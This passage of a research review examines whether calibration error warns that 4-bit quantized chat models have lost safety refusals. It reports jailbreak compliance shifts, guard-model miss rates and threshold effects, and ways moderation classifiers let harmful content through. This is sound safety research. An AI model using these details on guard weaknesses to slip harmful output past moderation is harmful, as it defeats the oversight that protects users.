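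Refusals might be sensitive to any disturbance of the weights, not just rounding. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tests this on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each. In one setting, the model is given the opening of a compliant reply and continues it. In the other, it receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts and writes the whole reply.

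Plain 4-bit rounding had opposite effects on two of the models. With the opening supplied, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. On the jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either setting.

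Kaya built other altered copies to see where these changes came from. The 4-bit copy uses W + E, where W is a weight matrix and E is its rounding error. Kaya shuffled the values of E within each group of 64 weights in three control copies, and replaced E with random noise of the same size in three more. A mirror copy used W − E.

| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak compliance (points) |
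|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six shuffled or random copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror copy | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The average shift across the six controls is close to zero, so a disturbance of this size does not by itself push either model in a fixed direction. The mirror copies shifted the opposite way from the real ones, although neither mirror result is significant on its own. Copies with half or twice the rounding error shifted roughly in proportion to that error. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error in that copy.

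Individual controls could still change refusals substantially. For Llama, the six controls produced shifts from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The real copy's shift of −10.3 points is less than two standard deviations from their average. Six copies give only a rough idea of the range, but they suggest that many different errors can cause a large shift in refusals, and that its direction is hard to predict.

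Quality measures did not predict the shifts in safety behaviour. Applying half of the rounding error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed the probability it gave to ordinary text. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, lowered that probability more than any other format in the main comparison. It cut Llama's jailbreak compliance by 16 points but left Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies almost unchanged.

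Kaya also ran 8-bit copies to measure ordinary instability. The judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes mostly cancelled out and no overall rate changed significantly. Counting only changed labels would have made these copies look affected.

The automated judge understated the harm in this study, whereas the keyword detector used by Abbas and colleagues overstated it. Based on Kaya's own labels for 800 replies, Qwen2.5-3B's increase was 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4), compared with 6.2 based on the judge's labels. The length limit cut off many replies just as they began to comply. Kaya usually counted these as harmful, while the judge tended to do so only if they already contained harmful content.

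### How often large losses occur

Some models appear in more than one study, which helps to distinguish real differences from those caused by measurement. In this table, a minus sign means fewer refusals or safe replies, or more compliance with jailbreaks.

| Model | Quantizer | Study | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | Kadadekar | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | NF4 | Abbas and colleagues | −0.4 |
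| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | Kadadekar | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | Kaya | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | Kadadekar | −20.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | Kaya | +5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | Kadadekar | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | Kharinaev and colleagues | −1.7 |

Different prompts and ways of counting refusals can easily account for a gap of several points, but they are unlikely to explain one of 60. The copies themselves probably differ. Several programs implement AWQ and GPTQ, with different settings and quantization data, and a conversion can fail. Kaya excluded a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B because it was so badly damaged. Its negative log-likelihood on ordinary replies rose by 9.3 per token, compared with 0.08 for the AWQ copy. The repetitive output of Kadadekar's Llama-3.2-1B copies suggests a similar problem.

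Losses of 10 points or more at 4 bits were also common in the study by Chen and colleagues. All four of their 4-bit copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat had one, although three came from methods that also train the model. Such losses were less common in the other studies. Abbas and colleagues found them in one of eight models, Kharinaev and colleagues found them in none of six 4-bit copies, and, by Kaya's own labels, they occurred in one of three models. Prasad and Pal found one clear loss, of 17.5 points, among nine models. Most other changes were a few points in either direction. Losses were generally larger at 2 or 3 bits.

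Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested 11 models with up to 72 billion weights, but they quantized each model's KV cache (its stored record of the conversation) instead of its weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, worsened by only 3%. The number of bits at which refusals collapsed varied widely between model families.

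A useful warning signal would therefore have to distinguish the badly affected copies from the many that changed little. A team would also have to measure it on the exact copy they plan to release, because another 4-bit copy of the same model may behave quite differently.

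## Why calibration and safety can move separately, and where they are linked

A change in ECE can warn of lost refusals only if the two tend to change together, and the ECE formula doesn't guarantee that they will.

Suppose two quantized versions of one model, A and B, give the same answers with the same confidences to 1,000 quiz questions. Each version answers 500 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 430 right, then answers the other 500 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 280 right. Accuracy is 0.04 below confidence in both groups, so each version has an ECE of 0.04. Each version then receives 200 harmful requests. Version A refuses 190 of them (95%) and version B refuses 80 (40%).

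ECE uses only the 1,000 pairs of a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark. It doesn't use the replies to harmful requests, so copy B's ECE would still be 0.04 whether it refused all of those requests or none. The two copies also have the same accuracy, Brier score and AUROC, because those depend on the same pairs.

Calibration and safety can move almost separately in real models. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate fell by 18.5 points under NF4, but none of its ECE changes on five question sets was clearly different from zero. Llama-3.2-1B's ECE on BoolQ rose by 0.037, while its refusal rate fell by only 0.4 points. Still, a model uses the same weights for quiz questions and harmful requests, so rounding them could often damage both calibration and refusals.

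### What ECE leaves out

ECE compares a model's confidence with whether its answers are correct, and doesn't measure whether the model should have given them. Accurate instructions for making a weapon are correct but unsafe, and a refusal is neither right nor wrong. This is less of a problem for safety tests with an answer key, such as TruthfulQA and BBQ. ECE on TruthfulQA, for example, would show whether a model is overconfident about common misconceptions. But TruthfulQA can miss a drop in refusals. Of the eight models that Abbas and colleagues tested under NF4, four refused significantly fewer harmful requests, and none changed significantly on TruthfulQA.

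Researchers also don't measure ECE on the same inputs that matter for refusals. Rounding errors vary from text to text, so a quantized model could handle school science almost as well as the original but handle harmful requests much worse.

Results from one set of harmful requests seem to carry over to another more easily. Kaya tested the same 4-bit copies on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests that includes reworded versions. Llama-3.2-3B, which had complied with fewer jailbreaks after quantization, also complied less here, and both Qwen models complied slightly more. Rewording requests to disguise them did not clearly change the effect of quantization in any of six comparisons. These results cover only three models, but they suggest that a modest set of harmful requests is more informative about refusals than a large quiz.

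Averaging can hide a dangerous change even when the test covers the right subject. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are about drug overdoses, and the model's confidence on them stays at 0.8 while its accuracy falls from 80% to 30%. That adds at most 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to ECE, well below the noise floor of about 0.03 for a test of this size with ten bins, so the team would probably not notice. A refusal rate is also an average and can hide a loss confined to one kind of request, but a team can break it down by type of request. Breaking down the ECE of a science quiz can't reveal such a loss, because the quiz contains no harmful requests.

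Finally, ECE on a multiple-choice test uses the probability of one chosen option, whereas refusal depends on the whole reply. Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request that takes ten sentences to answer, with a 20% chance of stopping to refuse before each sentence. It finishes 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of such replies. If rounding lowers that chance to 10%, it finishes 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, even though the probability of the first word could be the same in both cases.

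Kaya tested this by having the model continue from the first zero, two or eight tokens of a compliant reply. With no tokens supplied, the original Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied, and 4-bit rounding raised its compliance slightly but significantly. Rounding also raised compliance once two tokens were supplied. Testing only how replies begin could therefore make the change seem negligible. Llama-3.2-3B in the MXFP4 format complied less often than the original at all three starting points, so the direction of the change again depended on the copy.

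Researchers could deal with this last difference by scoring whole replies, since confidence measures for free text already exist. They would still need to decide what confidence in a reply to a harmful request should be compared with.

### What calibration on harmful requests could mean

One idea is to compare a model's probability of refusing with how often it refuses. For a request x, the probability of refusing is

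r(x) = Σ P(y | x)

where the sum runs over every possible reply y that is a refusal. If the product samples replies using the model's own probabilities, r(x) is the refusal rate by construction. A model with r(x) = 0.95 refuses 95% of the time and one with r(x) = 0.40 refuses 40% of the time. Both match perfectly, so this kind of calibration error would be zero for copy A and for copy B.

The two numbers can differ if the product uses another sampling rule. For example, a program that always picks the most probable token might never refuse a request for which r(x) is 0.40. The sampling rule causes this mismatch, and removing the mismatch would not make the model safer.

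A more meaningful comparison needs a label from outside the model, such as a human judgement of whether the request is harmful. The probability of refusing then acts as a forecast of that label. If the model is calibrated, about 90% of the requests it refuses with probability 0.9 should be harmful.

An unsafe model can get a perfect score even on this measure. Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and a model refuses each one with probability 0.5. Half of the requests are harmful, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but it complies with half of the harmful ones. Removing 80 harmless requests would make 83% of the remainder harmful and raise the calibration error to 0.33, although the model would behave as before. A team wants discrimination, meaning high refusal probabilities for harmful requests and low ones for harmless requests.

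A team could also test how well the model predicts its own refusals by asking for forecasts and checking them against its replies. Copy B could refuse only 40% of harmful requests and still be perfectly calibrated on this test, as long as it forecast that rate correctly.

### The best case for a link

Calibration and safety may be linked because the same rounding errors affect everything a model does. These errors most easily flip quiz answers and refusals that the original model only narrowly preferred. A quantized copy with large errors should then lose answers and refusals together, and a large change in calibration might be a sign of both.

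Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways a copy can depart from its original. Distributional risk is the average distance between the two models' option probabilities. Boundary risk is the share of decisions that change, with extra weight on close ones. They give safety filters and systems that must decide whether to answer as examples of where boundary risk matters. ECE measures neither risk, so it could at best be an indirect sign of them.

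How useful that sign is depends on which decisions have the smaller margins. If rounding adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every margin, the bell-curve formula for flips gives these rates:

| Noise (σ) | Decisions with margin 1 that flip | Decisions with margin 3 that flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 31% | 7% |

If quiz answers have a margin of 1 and refusals a margin of 3, the quiz gives early warning. At σ = 1, many answers have flipped but almost no refusals have, so the team has time to react. If the margins are swapped, 16% of refusals have flipped while the quiz results still look normal. Margins also vary within each group, and jailbreaks are designed to make the refusal margin small.

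This account makes predictions that researchers can check:

- Among copies of one model, those with larger changes in calibration should also have larger changes in refusals.
- The changed refusals should mostly be ones where the original was close to complying.
- The association should be stronger at 2 or 3 bits, where errors are large, than between 8-bit and 6-bit copies.
- Quizzes with many near ties should give earlier warning than easy ones.

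The first prediction concerns the size of the change in refusals, not its direction. Random noise can still lower the refusal rate on average if the original model refuses nearly everything, because it has more refusals to lose than to gain. Gemma-3-1B refused about 91% of harmful requests in 16 bits. Figures from Abbas and colleagues imply that under NF4 it stopped refusing about 12% of the requests and began refusing another 6%. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% in 16 bits, so it had even more refusals to lose, but NF4 changed the outcome on only 0.8% of requests, presumably because its refusals had wide margins.

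Kaya's results suggest that rounding can also shift a model's general readiness to refuse. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B refused fewer safe requests and gave more harmful replies, while Llama-3.2-3B moved the other way on both. This resembles the shifts towards "yes" or "no" that explained the largest ECE losses on BoolQ. But the constant that rounding adds to the score for "no" on that reading quiz is not a measure of what it adds to the score for refusing.

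If the same rounding errors harm both quiz answers and refusals, the share of changed answers should be a more reliable sign of that harm than ECE, which can miss changed answers and can rise even when no answers change.

### Guard models

Calibration directly affects safety when a system acts on a model's estimated probability of harm. Many chat products include a guard model, a separate classifier that scores how likely the user's prompt or the chatbot's reply is to be harmful. The product blocks anything that scores above a threshold, often 0.5.

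Suppose a guard gives an item a harm score of 0.60, which is a log-odds of ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. If rounding lowers every log-odds by 1, the item's log-odds becomes −0.59 and its score falls to 0.36, so the guard lets it through. The same happens to every item that originally scored between 0.50 and 0.73. An item at 0.95 falls only to 0.87 and stays blocked.

ECE can detect this shift because it is now computed from labels that mark each item as harmful or safe. If 100 items all scored 0.60 and 60 of them are harmful, the original guard blocks all 100 and has an ECE of zero. After the shift, it classifies all 100 as safe with confidence 0.64 and is right on 40, so its ECE is 0.24 and the 60 harmful items get through. A shift of +1 would instead raise the scores to 0.80 and the ECE to 0.20 without changing any decision. A team that sees ECE rise therefore still has to check whether the quantized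 guard is missing more harmful items.

Guards are often badly calibrated before quantization. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues measured ECE for nine guards on 12 benchmarks, using the probabilities of each guard's "safe" and "unsafe" labels. On prompts, average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On replies, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a HarmBench classifier. ECE also varied widely between benchmarks. WildGuard's ECE on prompts was 4.4% on one and 33.8% on another.

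Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%, so these guards were often overconfident. However, few of their scores lie close enough to 0.5 for a moderate shift from quantization to change the decision. Quantization could change more decisions in a better calibrated guard with more scores in the middle of the range.

WildGuard had a different problem on prompts from jailbreak attacks, where its F1 score was 92.8% but its ECE was 34.9%. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful items that the guard flags, and a score that high means at least 86% of all verdicts were right. Overconfidence can therefore account for at most 14 points of the ECE. The rest must be underconfidence, which means that many correct verdicts were too close to 0.5, where rounding is most likely to change them.

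Quantizing the chatbot may also affect an unchanged guard. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard's ECE depended on which chatbot had written the replies, ranging from 9.2% for Qwen to 37.3% for Koala. Some of that range is due to chance, because each chatbot supplied only a small part of the data. But quantization changes how a chatbot words its replies, so a team should test the guard on both the old and new replies.

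A guard can also misclassify damaged replies. When Liu and colleagues replaced every reply with a single space, three versions of Llama Guard gave the blank reply an average 62% to 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 16% to 29% after an unsafe one. The guards' ratings of the reply therefore depended partly on the prompt. If a quantized chatbot answered harmful requests with empty or meaningless text, such a guard might count it as harmful compliance.

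### Low ECE in a moderator that misses harmful content

Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, tested general chat models and dedicated guards as moderators in 2026. The benchmark combines seven safety datasets with about 200 items each, roughly half of them harmful, and asks each model to flag an item or leave it. The five chat models in the main ranking had these results, with calibration error also measured separately for harmful and harmless items:

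| Model | ECE | ECE, harmful items | ECE, harmless items | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 | 54% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 | 8% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 26% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 | 10% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 | 8% | 85% |

A team that chose the model with the lowest ECE would pick OLMo, which misses more than half of the harmful content. Llama has the highest ECE and misses only 8%, but it flags nearly everything. The separate figures for harmful and harmless items show where each model goes wrong, which the overall ECE does not.

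Hu then fitted one temperature for each model, which cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. No decision changed, so OLMo still missed 54% of harmful items. Temperature scaling helped much less in Liu and colleagues' tests, where it lowered the average ECE on replies for eight of the nine guards, but by less than four points each, and raised MD-Judge's by three. They fitted the temperature on one dataset and applied it to the others, whereas Hu fitted it on half of the pooled test items and measured ECE on the other half. That probably explains part of the difference, and it suggests that a team should fit any correction on the kind of content its product receives.

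OLMo's low ECE also did not make its confidence useful for choosing which items a person should review. When reviewers took the half of the items with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo.

Some of these differences reflect a model's preference for one answer letter. Swapping which letter meant "flag" and which meant "do not flag" reversed the main direction of error in 4 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, all involving Gemma or OLMo. NF4 changes such preferences in small models, so quantization could also alter a moderator's balance of misses and false alarms.

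The dedicated guards were better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.13 on datasets that did not overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the chat models. Llama Guard 3 still missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma 50.2%. Guards with similar accuracy can also differ in the quality of their probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports F1 scores of 84.9 for its own LLaDA-Guard, 84.8 for WildGuard and 82.8 for Qwen3Guard, but WildGuard and Qwen3Guard ranked worse on the Brier score and negative log-likelihood.

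No published study appears to measure a guard's ECE before and after quantization. Hu ran one larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, in quantized form on some datasets and in 16 bits on others, so the results cannot separate the effect of quantization from that of the data. The nearest evidence concerns accuracy. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that GPTQ cut the memory needed by a guard with 14 billion weights by a factor of 4.2 and kept over 98% of its benchmark accuracy.

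That result is compatible with a safety loss. If the original guard was right on 90% of a balanced test, a guard that keeps 98% of that accuracy is right on 88.2%. If all the new errors were on harmful items, the guard would miss another 3.6% of them. It could miss even more if it also raised fewer false alarms, because those would offset the extra misses in the average. A team can check by running both guards on the same labelled items and counting the misses at the product's threshold.

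### Systems that answer only when confident

Confidence also affects safety in a system that answers only when the model's confidence is above a cutoff such as 0.8. If quantization makes the model overconfident, the system will answer questions it should have declined.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* avoids treating confidence as a true probability. Its basic method, conformal risk control, chooses the cutoff from labelled questions:

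1. Run the model on half of the available questions, which for ARC-Challenge is 586, and record its uncertainty about each chosen answer.
2. For each of 100 possible cutoffs, count the questions the system would answer and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true error rate, set so that the true rate should exceed it only 5% of the time.
4. Keep the loosest cutoff whose upper limit is no more than 10%.

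The method is cautious because it leaves a margin for chance. Even if every answer a cutoff lets through is correct, the method accepts the cutoff only if there are at least 29 such answers. With 400 answered questions, at most about 7% can be wrong.

The table gives average results over 500 random splits of the questions, with a new cutoff fitted for each precision.

| Model | Precision | Accuracy on all questions | Questions answered | Errors among those answered |
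|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16-bit | 87.4% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit | 84.6% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 82.4% | 69.5% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit | 79.3% | 61.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16-bit | 77.7% | 29.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4-bit | 74.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |

The 8-bit copies also stayed within the limit on average. The 4-bit Gemma answered only about 34 of 586 questions, which is safe but of little use.

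Error exceeded the 10% limit in 8% to 15% of individual splits, depending on the model and precision, against a target of 5%. The rate was already 9% to 11% at 16-bit precision, so quantization did not cause most of the excess. The 4-bit Gemma had the highest rate, 15%, where four mistakes among 34 answers are enough to exceed the limit.

These results depend on refitting the cutoff after quantization. The experiment did not test the 16-bit cutoff on a 4-bit copy, but a change of prompt gives some idea of the risk of reusing an old cutoff. When Qwen3-4B was prompted to reason step by step, the answers that passed the old cutoff had an error rate of 20.3%, twice the limit. A new cutoff lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. Quantization may shift the scores less than that prompt did, but the same study recommends a new cutoff whenever the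 precision changes.

The method works at any level of ECE as long as the score ranks doubtful answers below reliable ones, so a poorly calibrated copy can still pass. However, the labelled questions need to resemble the ones users will ask. When the share of hard questions rose from a third to a half, the 16-bit Qwen3-4B exceeded the error limit in 47% of splits, up from 11%. A cutoff fitted to a quantized copy on easy science questions could fail in the same way once users ask harder ones.

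## Direct tests of calibration as a warning of safety loss

A warning based on calibration must flag most of the quantized copies that have become less safe, because a team would ship any it missed, and it must pass most of the others. Prasad and Pal found that 4-bit AWQ left seven of nine chat models no easier to attack, so a rule that flagged every AWQ copy would send those seven for unnecessary testing. The warning must also work on new models, since a team already has safety results for the models it used to choose the warning threshold. In tests of KV-cache quantization, Xu and colleagues found that the precision at which refusals collapsed varied by up to four bits between model families, so a threshold that suits one family may fail on another.

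Suppose 20 of 100 copies have lost refusals, and the warning flags 16 of those 20 and 24 of the other 80. If the team runs safety tests only on the flagged copies, it tests 40 instead of 100 but ships four bad ones. Estimating how often the warning flags good and bad copies takes many copies. If a warning flagged all seven of the bad copies in a study, its true catch rate could still be as low as 65%.

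### First-token confidence on harmful requests

Kadadekar tested whether calibration could warn of safety loss in the AWQ and GPTQ copies that had lost many refusals. The test covered six original models, five AWQ copies and six GPTQ copies. The researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible first tokens of its reply, without letting it write any text. The figures for each copy are in Banterhearts' *Mechanistic Safety Probing Under Quantization* (2026), a technical report from the project behind the paper.

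The researchers took the highest first-token probability as the model's confidence. They also calculated the entropy, −Σ p ln p, and the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p², summed over all possible first tokens. Both are low when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Earlier research had suggested that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so the researchers expected a copy that was becoming less likely to refuse to also become less certain about how to begin.

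The table shows the results alongside the change in refusal rate, measured by searching for refusal phrases. The refusal figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B come from Banterhearts' *Quality-Safety Correlation Under Quantization* (2026), and those for Qwen2.5-7B come from Banterhearts' *Alignment Robustness Under Quantization* (2026). The "proxy ECE" is the project's own substitute for ECE.

| Copy | Confidence | Entropy | Proxy ECE | Refusal (points) |
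|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +0.076 | −0.394 | −0.037 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | −0.002 | +0.073 | −0.050 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | −0.014 | +0.083 | −0.001 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPTQ | +0.043 | −0.147 | −0.100 | −47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AWQ | +0.002 | +0.031 | +0.005 | −24.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | +0.012 | −0.052 | −0.128 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | +0.021 | −0.219 | −0.017 | −20.9 |
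| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | +0.041 | −0.177 | −0.175 | −19 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −0.011 | +0.061 | +0.060 | −15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | −0.014 | +0.092 | +0.026 | −14 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | +0.037 | −0.109 | +0.024 | −12.3 |

The change in confidence depended mostly on the quantizer. Confidence rose in five of the six GPTQ copies and changed by no more than 0.014 in any AWQ copy. In Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ raised average confidence from 0.294 to 0.370, while the refusal rate measured by phrase search fell from 93.6% to 25.5%. Measured by the model judge, the refusal rate fell by 44 points. The AWQ copy's refusal rate fell nearly as much, but its confidence barely changed.

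Banterhearts reports correlations of 0.068 for confidence, 0.083 for entropy and 0.088 for Gini impurity with an index of how much the wording of a model's refusals has changed. The index does not measure the loss of refusals itself. Neither changes in confidence (p = 0.788) nor changes in entropy (p = 0.606) separated the hidden-danger copies from the rest. Kadadekar concludes that calibration is not a usable screen.

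The project also warns that a check based on confidence would pass the most dangerous GPTQ copies. This is true if the check treats rising confidence as a good sign. A check that flagged any change above 0.02 in either direction would catch the worst copy and four other GPTQ copies, but it would still pass Phi-2 and every AWQ copy.

### An ECE without right answers

The first token of a reply to a harmful request is neither correct nor incorrect, so Banterhearts used entropy in place of accuracy. The resulting measure is not standard ECE, because it does not depend on whether predictions are correct.

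Suppose two models each give their most likely first token a probability of 0.5. One gives the remaining 0.5 to a single alternative, and the other spreads it evenly over 500 tokens. Their confidence is equal, but their entropies are 0.69 and 3.80, so the proxy could rate them differently without measuring how they respond to the request. Confidence doesn't measure this either. A model that begins every reply with "I" has a first-token confidence of 1 whether it continues with "can't help with that" or "would be happy to help".

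The proxy fell in seven of the 11 copies, although all 11 had lost refusals. A rule that flagged rises of more than 0.02 would have flagged only the three copies with the smallest losses. Banterhearts interprets a fall in the proxy as a model becoming better calibrated about its decisions not to refuse. The proxy cannot support that interpretation, because its calculation does not include whether the model refused.

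The published correlations cover confidence, entropy and Gini impurity, but not the proxy ECE. In the table, the change in the proxy ECE has a correlation of −0.15 with the size of the refusal loss. The probe is therefore evidence about first-token confidence. ECE measured on quiz questions, which have right and wrong answers, is a different quantity.

### What 11 copies can show

With 11 copies, a correlation of 0.068 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.56 to 0.64. A study of this size would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.76 or more. The true uncertainty is wider because the 11 copies come from only six models, and copies of the same model tend to behave alike.

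The published correlations also don't match the values printed for each copy. Recalculating from those values gives correlations with the refusal-wording index of 0.25 for confidence and −0.30 for entropy, instead of 0.068 and 0.083. The analysis may have used another version of the index, since the paper lists 0.43 for Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ and the technical report lists 0.71. None of these correlations is statistically significant, but the recalculated ones are farther from zero.

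In these copies, the index correlates with refusal loss at 0.84, so it is a reasonable stand-in, but it can rank individual copies in the wrong order. The GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 48 points and has an index of 0.15, while the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B lost 21 points and has an index of 0.30. Correlating the change in confidence directly with refusal loss gives 0.27, with an interval of −0.39 to 0.75. The positive value means confidence rose more in the copies that lost more refusals, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The interval is compatible with no link, a moderate link in the expected direction or a strong one in the opposite direction.

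The changes in confidence and refusals also have different baselines. The researchers measured confidence in Hugging Face Transformers both before and after quantization. They measured the refusals of the original models in Ollama, which runs llama.cpp, and those of the AWQ and GPTQ copies in Transformers. For the two 7-billion-weight models, the refusal baseline was an 8-bit copy instead of the 16-bit original. Banterhearts acknowledges that the change of program may explain part of the refusal losses. If it does, a probe run entirely in Transformers could not predict that part.

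### A comparison group with no safe copies

To test whether a measure can warn of lost refusals, researchers need both copies that lost them and copies that did not, but refusal fell by at least 12 points in all 11 copies here. Seven are hidden-danger rows. The other four, the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, also lost quality.

The test therefore measured whether confidence can distinguish safety losses that a quality check would miss from those it would catch. A perfect detector of safety loss would have failed this test because it would have flagged both groups. The probe included no copies with stable refusal rates, although the project had many in the GGUF formats from Q8_0 to Q4_K_M.

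The technical report also labels the groups inconsistently. Its tables mark both Qwen2.5-7B copies as hidden-danger rows, which would give nine hidden-danger copies and two others. Kadadekar's paper leaves both out of the hidden-danger group, giving seven and four. The technical report's published statistics fit the paper's grouping. The average change in entropy is −0.080 for the paper's seven hidden-danger copies and −0.050 for the other four, as the report states. The p-value of 0.788 also fits this grouping, whereas comparing nine copies with two would give 0.58.

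Comparing seven cases with four gives an AUROC of 0.45 for the change in confidence, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, so even for this narrower question the result is too imprecise to rule out a useful signal.

All four comparison copies are Qwen models, so any trait that sets Qwen apart from the other families will look like a sign of safety. This probably explains the one significant group difference in the technical report, which is the length of the "refusal direction" (a model's average activations on harmful requests minus its average activations on harmless ones). The direction was longer in the comparison group (54.9 against 19.0, p = 0.036). But quantization changed its length by less than 3% in every copy, so the length mainly reflects which model was measured. Phi-2 has the longest direction of all six models and still lost 55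 points under GPTQ.

Another probe measured rounding error in the 5% of neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless requests. The error was about 1.4 times as large as in other neurons, and it was larger in every copy. Banterhearts concludes that all quantized models suffer this damage but only some become unsafe. The 11 copies don't support that conclusion, because none of them had the damage and kept its refusals.

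### ECE and refusals in eight small models

Abbas and colleagues measured ECE in the conventional way, on questions with known answers, and counted refusals in the same copies. The two sets of results can therefore be compared, although the study did not set out to test ECE as a warning. The table shows each model under NF4. It includes only the ECE changes whose 95% interval excludes zero, since the paper's appendix lists no others.

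| Model | Refusals at 16 bits | Change under NF4 (points) | Clear ECE changes under NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63.1% | −18.5 | None |
| SmolLM2-360M | 14.4% | −9.8 | ARC-Easy +0.019 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 90.6% | −6.2 | HellaSwag +0.023, BoolQ −0.020 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 4.8% | −4.0 | BoolQ +0.154 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | −0.8 | BoolQ −0.071 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.3% | −0.4 | BoolQ +0.037 |
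| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 91.5% | +1.0 | None |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.2% | +1.2 | BoolQ −0.022, PIQA −0.012 |

The refusal losses in the first four rows are statistically significant. The largest loss came with no clear change in ECE, and the two largest rises in ECE came with losses of only 4.0 and 0.4 points. In a later run, SmolLM2-1.7B's loss was 18.8 points whether replies were limited to 64 or 256 tokens, so short replies do not explain it.

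A team might flag any copy whose ECE clearly rose on at least one set of questions. That rule would flag four of the eight models, including three of the four with significant safety losses. It would miss SmolLM2-1.7B and wrongly flag Llama-3.2-1B. Four flags assigned at random would catch at least three of the four losses 24% of the time. Flagging clear changes in either direction would be no better than guessing, because it would flag three of the four models with losses and three of the four without.

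The rule looks better when the 8-bit copies are included. No model lost a significant share of its refusals under LLM.int8(), and only one of the eight copies, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had a clear rise in ECE (0.009). Across all 16 copies, the rule catches three of the four losses and passes ten of the 12 other copies. Flagging the same number of copies at random would do at least as well about 6% of the time, so this is some evidence for a link between rising ECE and lost refusals.

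The number of bits explains part of that result. Flagging every NF4 copy, without measuring anything, would catch all four losses and wrongly flag four of the 12 other copies. ECE raises fewer false alarms than that rule but misses the worst loss. Some of the ECE flags are probably due to chance, because each copy is tested on five question sets. With 95% intervals, an unchanged copy has about a 12% chance of showing an apparent rise in ECE on at least one set, so about two of 16 unchanged copies would be flagged.

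ECE looks better as a warning when the loss is measured as a share of the original refusals. SmolLM2-135M originally refused only 4.8% of harmful requests, so a drop of 4.0 points meant losing more than four-fifths of its refusals. By this measure it had the largest loss as well as the largest rise in ECE. However, once the shift towards "no" answers on BoolQ is corrected, ECE falls instead of rising for both SmolLM2-135M and Llama-3.2-1B. The rule would then raise no false alarm under NF4, but it would catch only two of the four losses.

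Calculating the full correlation between ECE and refusals requires all 80 ECE changes, including the small ones. Other researchers could do this because Abbas and colleagues have released the score of every answer option.

### Quality metrics that change direction between models

A warning also needs to mean the same thing in every model. If higher ECE accompanied lost refusals in one model and extra refusals in another, no single threshold would work for both. Only two models in the table had both a significant refusal loss and a clear change in ECE on BoolQ, and ECE rose in one and fell in the other.

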